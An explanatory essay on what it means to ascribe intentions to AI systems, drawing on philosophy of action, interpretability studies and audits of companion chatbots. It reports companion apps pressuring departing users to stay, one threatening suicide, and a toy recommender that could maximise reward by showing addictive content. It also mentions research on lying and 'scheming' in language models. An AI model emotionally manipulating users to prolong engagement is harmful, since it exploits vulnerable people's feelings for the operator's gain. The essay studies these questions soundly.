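# Attributing intent to AI systems: what it means for an AI to act intentionally, and how to tell

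## What intention means and which AI systems it is ascribed to

An agent's intention is what it aims to bring about by acting. People constantly ascribe intentions to one another, and many now ascribe them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. When a user says goodbye to a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend or partner) and it responds with a plea to stay, a typical remark from the user is "it tried to keep me talking."

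Such pleas are common. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular apps. They ran 200 conversations per app, each with a language model playing the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and recorded the reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies put some emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, the wellness app Flourish, produced no such replies. Such pressure can also prolong conversations. In a later experiment with 1,161 people, those whose chatbot answered the farewell with "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after a plain goodbye.

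The replies kept people talking, and a user who says "it tried to keep me talking" may mean only that. The user may also mean that the words were a plea, as an actor's lines can be. A stronger reading is that the system produced those words because they would prolong the conversation. Sometimes "it" refers to the company, which usually earns more from longer sessions through advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. The experiment shows that the first two readings can be true when the third is false. The researchers had copied the reply to the farewell from the apps and fixed it in advance. Participants therefore received a plea that kept them talking, but no model had chosen it, and any attempt to prolong the conversation was the experimenters'.

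Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, attributes intent to the makers of AI companions, concluding from diaries and interviews with 16 young adults in romantic relationships with companions that the design of these systems serves to retain users. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Diaries are good evidence of what companions write and how it feels to read it, but much weaker evidence of what anyone at the company intended. People's readiness to describe an AI as trying to do something is also weak evidence of intent. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, recalls the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy of 1996 that "died" if neglected, and the sociologist Sherry Turkle's observation that people attribute life and mind to machines with very little intelligence.

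### Three uses of one word

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe begins *Intention* (1957) with three ordinary uses of the word. Someone can have an intention for the future, such as to finish a report by Friday. Someone can act intentionally, which means doing something on purpose rather than by accident or reflex. And someone can act with a further intention, as when a person opens a window to cool the room. Philosophers call this further intention the intention with which the person acts.

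One of these can occur without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the case of a person who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book, and so has an intention for the future without having acted on it. In idle behaviour, such as drumming one's fingers, a person may act intentionally but for no particular reason, and so with no further intention. Anscombe nevertheless denied that the word has three meanings, and much of the philosophy of intention since then has tried to explain what unites its uses. Most philosophers now look for the answer in a mental state of intending, which Michael Bratman, for one, treats as a kind of plan in his planning theory.

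For the companion app, the three uses give three different claims: that the system produced its plea on purpose, that it produced the plea in order to prolong the chat, or that it decided on Monday to keep the user from leaving on Friday. "It tried to keep me talking" is most naturally a claim of the second kind, about the intention with which the system acted. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) sets out to define this notion for AI systems.

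Intentionality is different from intention. Philosophers use the word for the feature that makes a mental state about something, as *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) explains in a discussion of language models. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, even if the believer isn't aiming at anything. The two are easy to confuse because "intentional" is the adjective for both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Grindrod that the words a language model produces refer to things, because the model produces them through a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if Grindrod is right, it doesn't follow that the model does the mapping on purpose, since a road sign also refers to the next town without intending anything.

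### End, means and side effect

An example from Ward and colleagues illustrates the remaining distinctions. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance payment. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would.

The insurance money is Bob's end, the outcome he acts to bring about. Burning the garage is his means. He wants the garage burnt only because that leads to the payout, but he does aim at burning it, and if the match went out he would strike another. The loss of the car is a side effect, because he causes it but does not act in order to cause it. It is a foreseen side effect because he knew it would happen. If the car had been out of sight behind the garage, its loss would have been an unforeseen side effect.

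Bob expected both to get the money and to destroy the car, and the fire caused both, so neither his knowledge nor the physical chain of events shows which outcome he intended. Ward and colleagues ask what Bob would do if an outcome were guaranteed without the fire. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would not set the fire. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still set it. Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, instead considers what people would do if their action no longer led to an outcome. Smokers would quit if cigarettes stopped giving pleasure, but not if cigarettes stopped damaging their lungs, so they smoke for the pleasure and accept the damage. Similarly, Bob would not set the fire if his insurance had lapsed, but he would if Alice had driven the car to work that day. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's formal definition of intention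 expresses comparisons of this general sort mathematically, as does the later definition that Ward and colleagues built on it.

Intended effects are harder to separate from side effects in the companion apps, even considering only the people who build them. De Freitas and colleagues found statistical signs that the pushy farewells drew more messages partly by making users angry, as some wrote back to protest. A designer who wrote a line to provoke those protests would intend the anger as a means, while one who wrote the same line to sound affectionate would cause it as a side effect. One could not tell from the users' reactions which purpose the designer had.

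### Anscombe's question and Davidson's causes

Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A person who knocks over a cup after being startled by a face at the window can explain what happened, but the explanation gives a cause, not a reason for acting. The question also does not apply if the person replies, "I was not aware I was doing that." It can therefore apply to an action under one description but not another. In an extract reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, for example, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. Where the question does apply, the answers form a chain. A man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill the cistern of a house, and fills the cistern to poison the people who live there. Each answer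 gives an intention with which he does the thing before it. Bob's chain runs from the match to the burning garage to the payout, and does not include Alice's car. On this view, calling an action intentional does not mean reporting an extra inner event that accompanied it.

Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. By Anscombe's definition, this is not the right kind of answer to "Why?", so he does not poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he does poison them intentionally, although he does not intend their deaths. Anscombe then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are. That doubt applies at least as strongly to language models, which will give a reason for almost anything when asked.

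The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that reasons had to be causes. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes it, a reason pairs a desire for some end with a belief that the action will serve it. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Suppose he also wants a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair would make the trip reasonable, but only the first explains why he went, and Davidson saw no way to account for the difference except by saying that it caused him to go. The account has a well-known gap, which Davidson helped to expose. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip fails. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers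 have proposed many repairs, such as requiring that the desire keep guiding the movement after starting it.

A follower of Davidson needs to find states inside an AI system that function as the belief and the desire, and to show that they produce its output. A follower of Anscombe would start with the system's behaviour and ask whether it is ordered as means to ends in a way that makes "Why?" a sensible question.

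### The systems

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as the position in a game, and outputs an action; the training set-up then returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it so that the total reward tends to rise. Some agents also contain a model of their surroundings and compare the predicted results of several actions before acting. Others go straight from observation to action, which makes it harder to find a counterpart to the belief, in Davidson's account, that a given action will bring a given result.

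Such an agent may not intend to get reward, because reward is a signal used in training and the trained agent may contain nothing that represents it. Reward can also leave open which means the agent will use. Ward and colleagues describe a toy recommender that receives a reward of 1 whenever its user watches what it shows and 0 otherwise. The user likes either comedy or drama, and the recommender can tell which. The user will also watch addictive content, whatever their taste. The recommender can get the maximum reward by matching the user's taste or by showing addictive content every time, so someone who knew only the reward could not tell whether it would be helpful or manipulative.

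A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples or with rewards, which are often derived from people's ratings of its answers. Training with rewards is reinforcement learning, so most chatbots are partly products of that method too. In use, the model receives a prompt, which may include instructions the user never sees. Software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete.

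A plea not to leave could enter at any of these stages. The original training text presumably includes many lovers begging their partners to stay, which the model could imitate. Fine-tuning may have favoured long conversations. The prompt may also describe a needy character, and on Character.ai that description may have been written by another user, since users create the characters there. De Freitas and colleagues recorded the replies, but the source of the pleas can't be determined from these. Flourish produced no such pleas, which they read as support for the idea that the makers' purposes shape what an app does. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one app.

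A prompt can easily change a model's character, which also makes it hard to say whose intention is in question. For example, a companion chatbot that begs its user to stay may, under another prompt, wish the user good night. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", points out that both researchers and users describe models in terms of beliefs, preferences and goals, often without evidence to justify it. It adds that ascribing such states is contested because a model has no single identity and can play many roles.

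Developers also run language models as agents. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or an email account. The model writes a tool call, the program executes it and adds the result to the model's text, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Many agents also have a memory, typically files where they store notes to read later. This brings them closer to the description of AI that *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which AI systems act autonomously, persist over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. It also provides some basis for ascribing intentions for the future to an agent, since the agent can write down at one step what it is to do at a much later one. A chatbot that answers a single message and keeps no record provides little basis for ascribing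 such intentions.

### Why it matters

Moral judgement falls mainly on intentional actions, according to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, although people also blame a drunk driver who injures someone by accident. The law makes finer distinctions, for instance between aiming at a result and acting while virtually certain that it will follow. Some of the wrongs that users need protection from are defined partly by intent. The traditional definition of lying includes an intention to deceive, but Ward and colleagues cite researchers who studied lying in language models without that requirement, on the ground that nobody had clearly defined intention for such systems. A rule against manipulating users could face the same problem if it required proof of an aim. A regulator who wrote the rule in terms of effects would avoid this problem and could count the extra messages, but would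 then have to explain how a manipulative companion differs from one whose users stay because they enjoy the conversation.

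## Whether an AI system can have intentions at all

The strong reading of "it tried to keep me talking" is that a companion app produces its plea because the plea will prolong the conversation. This can be true only if the app can have aims. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has aims if treating it as though it has them predicts its behaviour well enough. Others think the answer depends on what happens inside the system, and some deny that anything a language model does could count as aiming at an outcome.

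### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance is to assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe from what it can perceive, and what it ought to want from its needs, then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, we predict that a thirsty animal that can see a pool will walk towards it, unless it also believes that a predator is waiting there.

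Applied to AI, the argument has two premises. The first is that to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance across a wide range of behaviour. The second is that some AI systems are predictable in this way, and much less predictable from the other stances. It follows that those systems have beliefs and desires, and that they act intentionally when their behaviour fits the pattern.

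Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, informally tested the second premise on ChatGPT 3.5. It told him that the novelist Balzac was married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and that he was not in Rome on his wedding day. When asked where Sally should go to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married, it gave the right destination. Nobody could predict these answers by tracing physical events through a network with billions of parameters, and the design stance lets us predict only that the answers will be appropriate. Frankish thinks that predicting their content requires crediting the system with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. On another trial, however, the system said the wedding was in Paris.

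A common objection is that a thermostat would qualify too, since one can say that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is colder. Dennett partly accepted this, but held that one should ascribe only the beliefs and desires needed to predict behaviour. A thermostat can't tell rooms and boilers from anything else, so it believes at most that "the something is too something". In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List applies a stricter test, ascribing agency only where doing so explains behaviour clearly better than a description without agency. The thermostat fails because the mechanical description is simple and complete. List thinks a chess computer also fails, because one can describe it as a rule that leads from each position to the next.

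That last verdict is awkward because Dennett uses the chess computer as an example of a system that one has to treat as an agent. Its opponent must ask what it is trying to capture, because nobody at the board can compute the rule it follows. A language model is also a rule, which maps a text to a set of probabilities. List allows that a system may become too complex to explain without referring to aims, and that it would then count as an agent. But whether such an explanation is feasible depends on who is explaining and with what tools. By this test, a chess program could be an agent for its opponent and a mechanism for its programmer.

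Another objection is that a description can be useful without being true. Dennett replied that a successful interpreter picks out a pattern that exists in the behaviour whether or not anyone notices it. List treats predictability as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in, much as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He also requires that the agent's mental states control its actions. A mental state controls an action if the agent would not perform the action without that state, and would still perform it in similar circumstances with it. My intention to vote "yes" controls the raising of my arm in this sense, but the exact state of my neurons does not, because my arm would still have gone up if slightly different neurons had fired. For the companion app, the question is whether it contains a state that represents a longer conversation,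 and whether its pleas occur when that state is present and stop when it is absent.

Even a generous use of the intentional stance may yield very few intentions. Frankish adopted Dennett's approach because it was the one most likely to favour language models, and still concluded that chatbots have many beliefs but only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and must answer as a cooperative speaker would, with replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. People inform and warn each other because they have needs that others can help to meet. A chatbot has no needs, so Frankish sees no reason to credit it with wanting to inform or comfort anyone. He thinks Replika, a companion app that collects information about its users, may have beliefs about them but has no desire to communicate with them. On this account, the companion app makes its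 plea on purpose, as a move in the game, but not in order to keep the user.

This conclusion depends on how the chatbot was trained. If a company had rewarded its model for long sessions, we could predict the model's replies to farewells better by assuming that it aims at long sessions than by assuming only that it plays the chat game. Dennett's rule would then allow us to attribute that aim to it. Frankish also explains that we should attribute more desires to people than to chatbots because people's speech is closely connected to much of their other behaviour. That contrast is weaker for AI agents that edit files and send emails.

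### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, observe that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so they check language models for both.

Five conditions for representation come from rival theories. An internal state must carry information about what it represents, and it must help to cause the system's behaviour. The system must reason with such states roughly as people reason with beliefs. The relations among the states must mirror the relations among the things they represent. Some process of selection must have produced the states, as evolution produced those in a toad's brain that respond to small, dark, moving objects.

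Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal activity, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves, so the researchers also altered the model's activity as if a square had changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which is good evidence that the model was using the information about the board.

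Goldstein and Levinstein support the other conditions with separate studies. Given the numerical codes for some reds, GPT-3 could work out codes for blues, which suggests that its internal states mirror the relations between colours. GPT-4 classified objects as mops much as people do, giving more weight to how an object was used than to why it was made. As for selection, training keeps the settings that reduce error. It adjusts them in a chosen direction, whereas evolution relies on random mutation, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters.

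However, Othello-GPT may rely on thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, which Goldstein and Levinstein concede would make it look less like a mind. A system can also represent something without believing it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report a test of probes meant to detect which statements a model takes to be true. The probes did worse than chance when the same statements were negated. To intend something, a system must also represent an outcome that has not yet happened and act to bring it about. There is some evidence of this too, for instance from a model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

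The evidence on dispositions is more mixed. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents more striking, which break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. Such behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning what the agent is trying to do.

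Against this, they note that an agent's goals come from the user's instructions and that each session starts from a blank slate. The first point seems weak, since an employee who files a report because the manager asked for it still intends to file it. The second does not apply to agents that keep notes for later sessions. They take the problem of instability most seriously. A slight change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its behaviour as different means to one end.

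Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each session produces a different agent, so the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem being written in another session. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied outputs, in which case contradictory answers would be a sign of lying rather than a lack of beliefs. The first reply is more promising, though it allows only intentions that end with the session. The second is too easy as it stands because almost any answer might please someone, so anyone defending it needs to say in advance what a model with this goal would never do. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust representations, but that whether they have robust dispositions to act is an open question. They want researchers to measure how well a model's strategies in games survive changes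 to the prompt.

A system may also be able to act for an end without having desires in the full sense. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs based on what they help to achieve over several steps. Many agents built on language models arguably meet this condition. Butlin's conditions for desires are stricter. Desires must figure in practical reasoning and belong to a coherent set of goals that the system acquired through learning. Most of these agents do not meet those conditions because designers set their goals.

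### Derived intentionality and sampling

The American philosopher John Searle argued that a computer does not come to understand anything by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. This argument rests on a distinction between original (or intrinsic) intentionality, the aboutness a state has in itself, and derived intentionality, the aboutness people give it. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, the engineer Joseph Keshet builds on Searle and gives an example of each. Someone who sees a dog in the yard has a thought about the dog, and would be mistaken if no dog were there. A thermometer showing 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken.

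To intend an outcome, a system needs some state that is about that outcome, though having such a state is not enough. If all of a model's states get their meaning from people, then so does any aim it might have, such as prolonging a conversation.

The main argument that a language model's states borrow their meaning is that the model learned words only from other words, and so has never connected them to the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the text itself connects the model to the world. People saw cats and wrote about them, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's internal states, and many models now take in images as well. Othello-GPT is also a difficulty for this view, because its internal representation of the board guided its moves whether or not anyone interpreted it. Millière and Buckner explain that a state of this kind can even be mistaken. If training selected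 it for tracking some feature, it misrepresents when something else triggers it, as a frog's fly-detecting state does when a bee triggers it. Keshet would answer that the state still means nothing to the system itself. However, he allows that a physical system could have intrinsic intentionality, and he offers no test for when one does.

Keshet's own argument is about moral responsibility:

1. Responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
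2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is what free will amounts to, so far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. They are therefore not morally responsible for anything.

One could accept this conclusion and still ascribe intentions to a model. List, for example, thinks great apes plausibly act on intentions and choose between alternatives, although they lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. Only the fourth premise gives a reason to doubt that a model can have intentions.

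Keshet defends that premise partly on the grounds that software picks each token partly at random. The same prompt can therefore lead to different replies, but randomness does not make the model the author of any of them. This is correct, as it would be for a person who decided everything by tossing coins. But developers can turn the randomness off, so that the software always takes the most probable token. The computation that made this token the most probable still occurs, and if a model chooses anything, it does so in that computation. Keshet replies that the computation merely reflects statistical patterns in human text, and that sampling plays no part in training. The claim about sampling is true of the first stage of training but not of reinforcement learning, which uses replies sampled from the model. Reinforcement learning can favour replies for their effects, including how long a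 user stays.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned in 2022 against casually saying that a language model "knows" or "believes" something when it is predicting likely continuations of a text. This is sensible as advice about wording. Others go further and argue that a model cannot have beliefs or aims because it only computes probabilities. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because the objective that shaped a system is not a full account of what the system does.

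Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out what an argument such as "it only computes probabilities" must show to rule out intentions. The explanation in terms of probabilities must compete with the one in terms of beliefs and aims, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must also be the better of the two. It is hard to show that they compete. A neuroscientist can explain in terms of nerve cells why someone reached for a glass, and few people would conclude that the person wasn't thirsty. The same argument would rule out intentions in human beings, so anyone who uses it against AI must either accept that conclusion or say what the difference is. Keshet names a difference, intrinsic intentionality, but the argument then depends on that premise, and the appeal to probabilities adds nothing. The explanation in terms of probabilities is also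 uninformative, since it fits any output a model could produce.

However, some explanations of this kind do compete. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model can report conscious experience without having any, because its training text contains so many human descriptions of experience. Similarly, the companion may plead only because the model is imitating the begging lovers in its training text. Unlike the appeal to probabilities, this explanation could be false. If it is true, the pleas should appear wherever a lover in a story would plead, even where pleading would drive the user away.

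Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss arguments from unreliable performance. A model that cannot count the letters in "strawberry" may fail only because it receives the word in chunks, so one failure doesn't prove that it lacks a general ability. This reply is less effective against the instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein. A model can have an ability that it fails to show on a particular occasion, but it can hardly be said to have an aim if the supposed aim stops guiding its behaviour whenever the wording changes.

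Their own position, which they call modest inflationism, takes people's habit of ascribing beliefs and desires to chatbots as a reasonable starting point, to be given up if there is good evidence against it. They restrict this to mental states with undemanding definitions. For example, they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor a definition of belief as an internal state that has a content and plays the right causal role. The habit is weak evidence, as the Tamagotchi suggests, and studies of what happens inside the models are stronger evidence. They class knowledge, belief and desire as undemanding and rational deliberation as demanding, but it is unclear where intention belongs. If an intention is just a desire and a belief that together produce an action, it is undemanding. Ascribing it to a language model is harder to justify if it requires deliberation or commitment to a plan.

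### Whose intention it would be

If something in a companion app aims to keep the user talking, it could be the trained network, a single conversation, the character the network plays, or the whole product with its prompt and memory. Frankish rules out the model as an abstract design, because abstract things don't cause anything. He settles on the physical copy running on a server, but allows that there might be a case for treating each chat session as a separate agent. List ascribes agency to the AI system as a whole rather than to the computer it runs on, just as we say that a person, not their brain, decided something.

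*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers another answer, describing a chatbot as playing a part. The network can produce text for a great many characters, and the prompt and the conversation so far narrow down which one it is playing. On this account, the wish that the user would stay belongs to the character, as the wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet. An audience can predict Hamlet's behaviour quite well from his aims, although nobody on the stage has them. The actor has other aims, such as giving a good performance, and Frankish in effect ascribes an aim of that sort to the model when he describes it as playing a chat game.

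The comparison with the theatre is limited because AI characters can affect real people. A character with access to an email account can send real emails, and an AI companion's plea can keep a real person talking. Calling a character's aims fictional does little to reassure us if those aims reliably steer what happens to people outside the fiction.

One way to choose between the candidates is to see what changes the behaviour. If an AI companion pleads with departing users whatever character it plays, the tendency probably comes from the network's training. If the pleas vanish when the character's description is rewritten, the character is the better candidate, and its author may have intended them. If they appear only after a user has mentioned being lonely, one would look to the particular conversation. The lack of a unified point of view may show only that one has to specify which candidate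 one is attributing the intention to, though Keshet treats it as a reason to deny agency altogether.

List argues that companies can meet the same conditions for agency that he applies to AI systems. A company could therefore intend for sessions to be longer even if nothing in its software did.

### Whether intention requires consciousness

Most of these positions do not require the system to be conscious, that is, to have experiences. Frankish stresses that, on Dennett's approach, beliefs and desires need not occur as conscious thoughts. List holds that a being could in principle choose and act on its intentions without experiencing anything, and Grzankowski and colleagues treat consciousness as separate from belief and desire, and more demanding. Goldstein and Levinstein mainly consider theories that explain representation in physical terms. Some philosophers instead explain representation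 in terms of conscious experience, and on their view Othello-GPT's internal board would not settle whether the system represents anything.

Keshet does not list consciousness among his premises, but he requires a first-person perspective and states that mean something to the system itself. It is hard to see how a system without experiences could have either.

In a survey by Colombatto and Fleming, 67% of US adults credited ChatGPT with some degree of consciousness, but Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Anyone who thinks that intention requires consciousness can therefore deny, without examining the companion's behavior, that it tried to keep its user talking. Even if the companion did try, it need not have felt anything when the user left, since Millière and Buckner point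 out that a limited form of agency does not entail consciousness.

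## Intention as a plan the agent holds to

A belief and a desire may be enough to explain why someone acted, but people also intend things they have not started to do. Michael Bratman's planning theory begins with these intentions and treats them as parts of plans, which are usually incomplete when people adopt them (*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, 1987).

### What an intention adds to a desire

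Suppose Ana wants to visit her mother on Saturday and also wants to spend that day walking in the hills. She can want both without being irrational. Once she decides to visit her mother, she has an intention, which does several things her desire did not. It settles what she will do. It resists reconsideration, so she doesn't ask herself every morning whether to go, although she might reconsider if her mother fell ill. It rules out conflicting options, so she turns down a lunch invitation for Saturday without comparing the lunch with the visit. It also prompts her to think about means, such as which train to catch. If she believes she must book a seat but never intends to book one, her plans are incoherent.

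Bratman thinks people need intentions because they have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate their actions. Ana's intention, for example, lets her mother buy food for two. A machine that could compare all its options afresh at every moment would have less use for intentions, at least when acting alone.

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman also argues that someone can do something intentionally without intending, at that moment, to do it. In his example, a person plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows this. If she hits the first target, she does so intentionally. But she can't have intended to hit it, because she was trying just as hard to hit the second and would have had to intend to hit both while knowing that this was impossible.

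### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990) turned Bratman's theory into a logic that could serve as a specification for artificial agents. The logic uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. An agent's beliefs leave some worlds open, and the agent chooses some of these. A goal is whatever holds in all the chosen worlds. An intention requires a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it believes it has achieved the goal, the goal is impossible, or the reason for pursuing it no longer holds. Ana would drop the goal of visiting her mother if she arrived at the house, learned that no trains were running, or heard that her mother was coming to stay with her instead.

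Cohen and Levesque derive the roles that Bratman gave to intentions from this definition. For example, an agent that misses one train will look for another, because a single failure is not one of the conditions for giving up.

Belief-desire-intention architectures put similar ideas into software. The program stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. It updates its beliefs from its sensors, lists options that would serve its desires, adopts one as an intention and looks up a plan for carrying it out. After executing a step, it repeats the cycle. In a design that Bratman helped to develop, a filter discards options that conflict with existing intentions, and an override lets through the few that deserve attention anyway. A delivery robot on its way to the third floor would ignore a new request from the basement but respond to a fire alarm. The override has to be sensitive enough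 for the robot to respond to emergencies, but not so sensitive that it never finishes a delivery.

These frameworks leave out much of what is needed to judge a system such as the companion app. In their basic form they have no utilities, so a persistent goal is either present or absent, with no measure of how much the agent values the outcome or what it would sacrifice for it. They also lack the counterfactual comparisons that separated Bob's end from his side effect. A list of Bob's goals does not determine whether he would burn his garage if the insurer were going to pay anyway. Researchers can read a belief-desire-intention program's intentions from the list that its programmer labelled "intentions", but a trained neural network contains no such list, so they have to work out which of its internal states, if any, play that role.

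### Intending one outcome without its consequences

Logics of this type also have trouble with side effects. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) illustrates this with Cohen and Levesque's example of a patient who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled, knowing it will hurt. In the simplest possible-worlds logic, an agent intends whatever is true in every world where its intentions succeed. The patient feels pain in all those worlds, so the logic implies that the patient intends to be in pain. It likewise implies that Bob intends to destroy Alice's car.

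Cohen and Levesque's answer relies on persistence. Pain is a goal in their technical sense because it holds in all the patient's chosen worlds, but the patient would drop it immediately on hearing of a painless treatment. This answer works only because the patient could come to believe that fillings need not hurt. It doesn't help when the agent can't conceive of one outcome without the other.

Khaitovich and Özgün describe a citizen who pays her taxes to avoid prosecution, in a monarchy that necessarily spends tax money on official ceremonies. "Her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" are true in the same possible worlds, and she knows it. Yet she may intend only the first. They attribute the difference to control, because she decides whether to pay but the monarch decides how to spend the money. This can't be the whole explanation, because she could prevent the spending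 by not paying. They mention more recent accounts on which an agent controls an outcome only if the agent's own actions are central to explaining it, which fits the case better.

Their repair adds a condition. An agent intends *p* only if *p* is true in every world where its intentions succeed and bringing about *p* would at least partly solve the decision problem that the agent faces. In symbols, the agent intends *p* in world *w* if and only if

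R(*w*) ⊆ [*p*] and f(*w*) ∈ s(*p*),

where R(*w*) is the set of worlds in which the agent's intentions in *w* succeed, [*p*] is the set of worlds in which *p* is true, f(*w*) is the agent's decision problem, and s(*p*) is the set of problems that *p* helps to solve. The citizen's problem is how to stay out of court. Paying her taxes helps to solve it and funding ceremonies does not, so she intends the first without intending the second.

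An earlier theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein also tied intentions to decision problems, but represented a problem as a way of dividing up the possible worlds. No such division can separate two statements that are true in exactly the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat problems as basic items with no internal structure. Their logic can therefore distinguish such statements, which makes it "hyperintensional". It still requires an agent's intentions to be consistent, and an agent still intends the known consequences that help to solve its problem.

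However, the function s is an input to the logic. To conclude that Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car, we must already have decided that destroying it was not part of his problem, which is usually the point in dispute. The logic shows how someone can consistently intend only one of two inseparable outcomes, but not how to find out which one an agent intends.

### Intention-like states in language models

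The philosopher Iwan Williams, in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, looks for states inside language models that behave like intentions. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, an interview about the paper, Williams sets out five marks of intention. The first is a directive function. A belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to match how things are, while an intention to put beer there is supposed to change them. The second and third are that intentions can concern the distant future or the next second, and can be as abstract as "get a well-paid job" or as exact as a dance step. The last two, which come largely from Bratman, are commitment, which includes settling on one option and sticking to it, and planning, in which one intention constrains others and requires the agent to find means of carrying it out.

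Williams's first candidate is the function vector. Given the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old", then the word "up", a language model will usually answer "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, expressible as a list of numbers, that helps cause such answers. When they added it to a model processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare". The vector therefore works something like an intention to give the opposite of whatever word appears.

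More recent research suggests that function vectors are less abstract than this. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found them nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost nothing in common. A person who intends to give the opposite of a word has the same intention whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. How well a vector steers the model also depends on how researchers construct it. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy by changing how they selected the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

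The second candidate comes from a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that a feature for "rabbit", a pattern of activity that represents the word, was already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. This suggests that the model considered the rhyme in advance, rather than choosing each word as it came and finding a rhyme only at the end.

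When the researchers then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote about a "powerful habit" instead, according to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), which changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme. When they suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. They could also insert a word that did not rhyme, such as "green", and the model would often write a line that led up to it. The intended word, if one may call it that, thus affected both the end and the means. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

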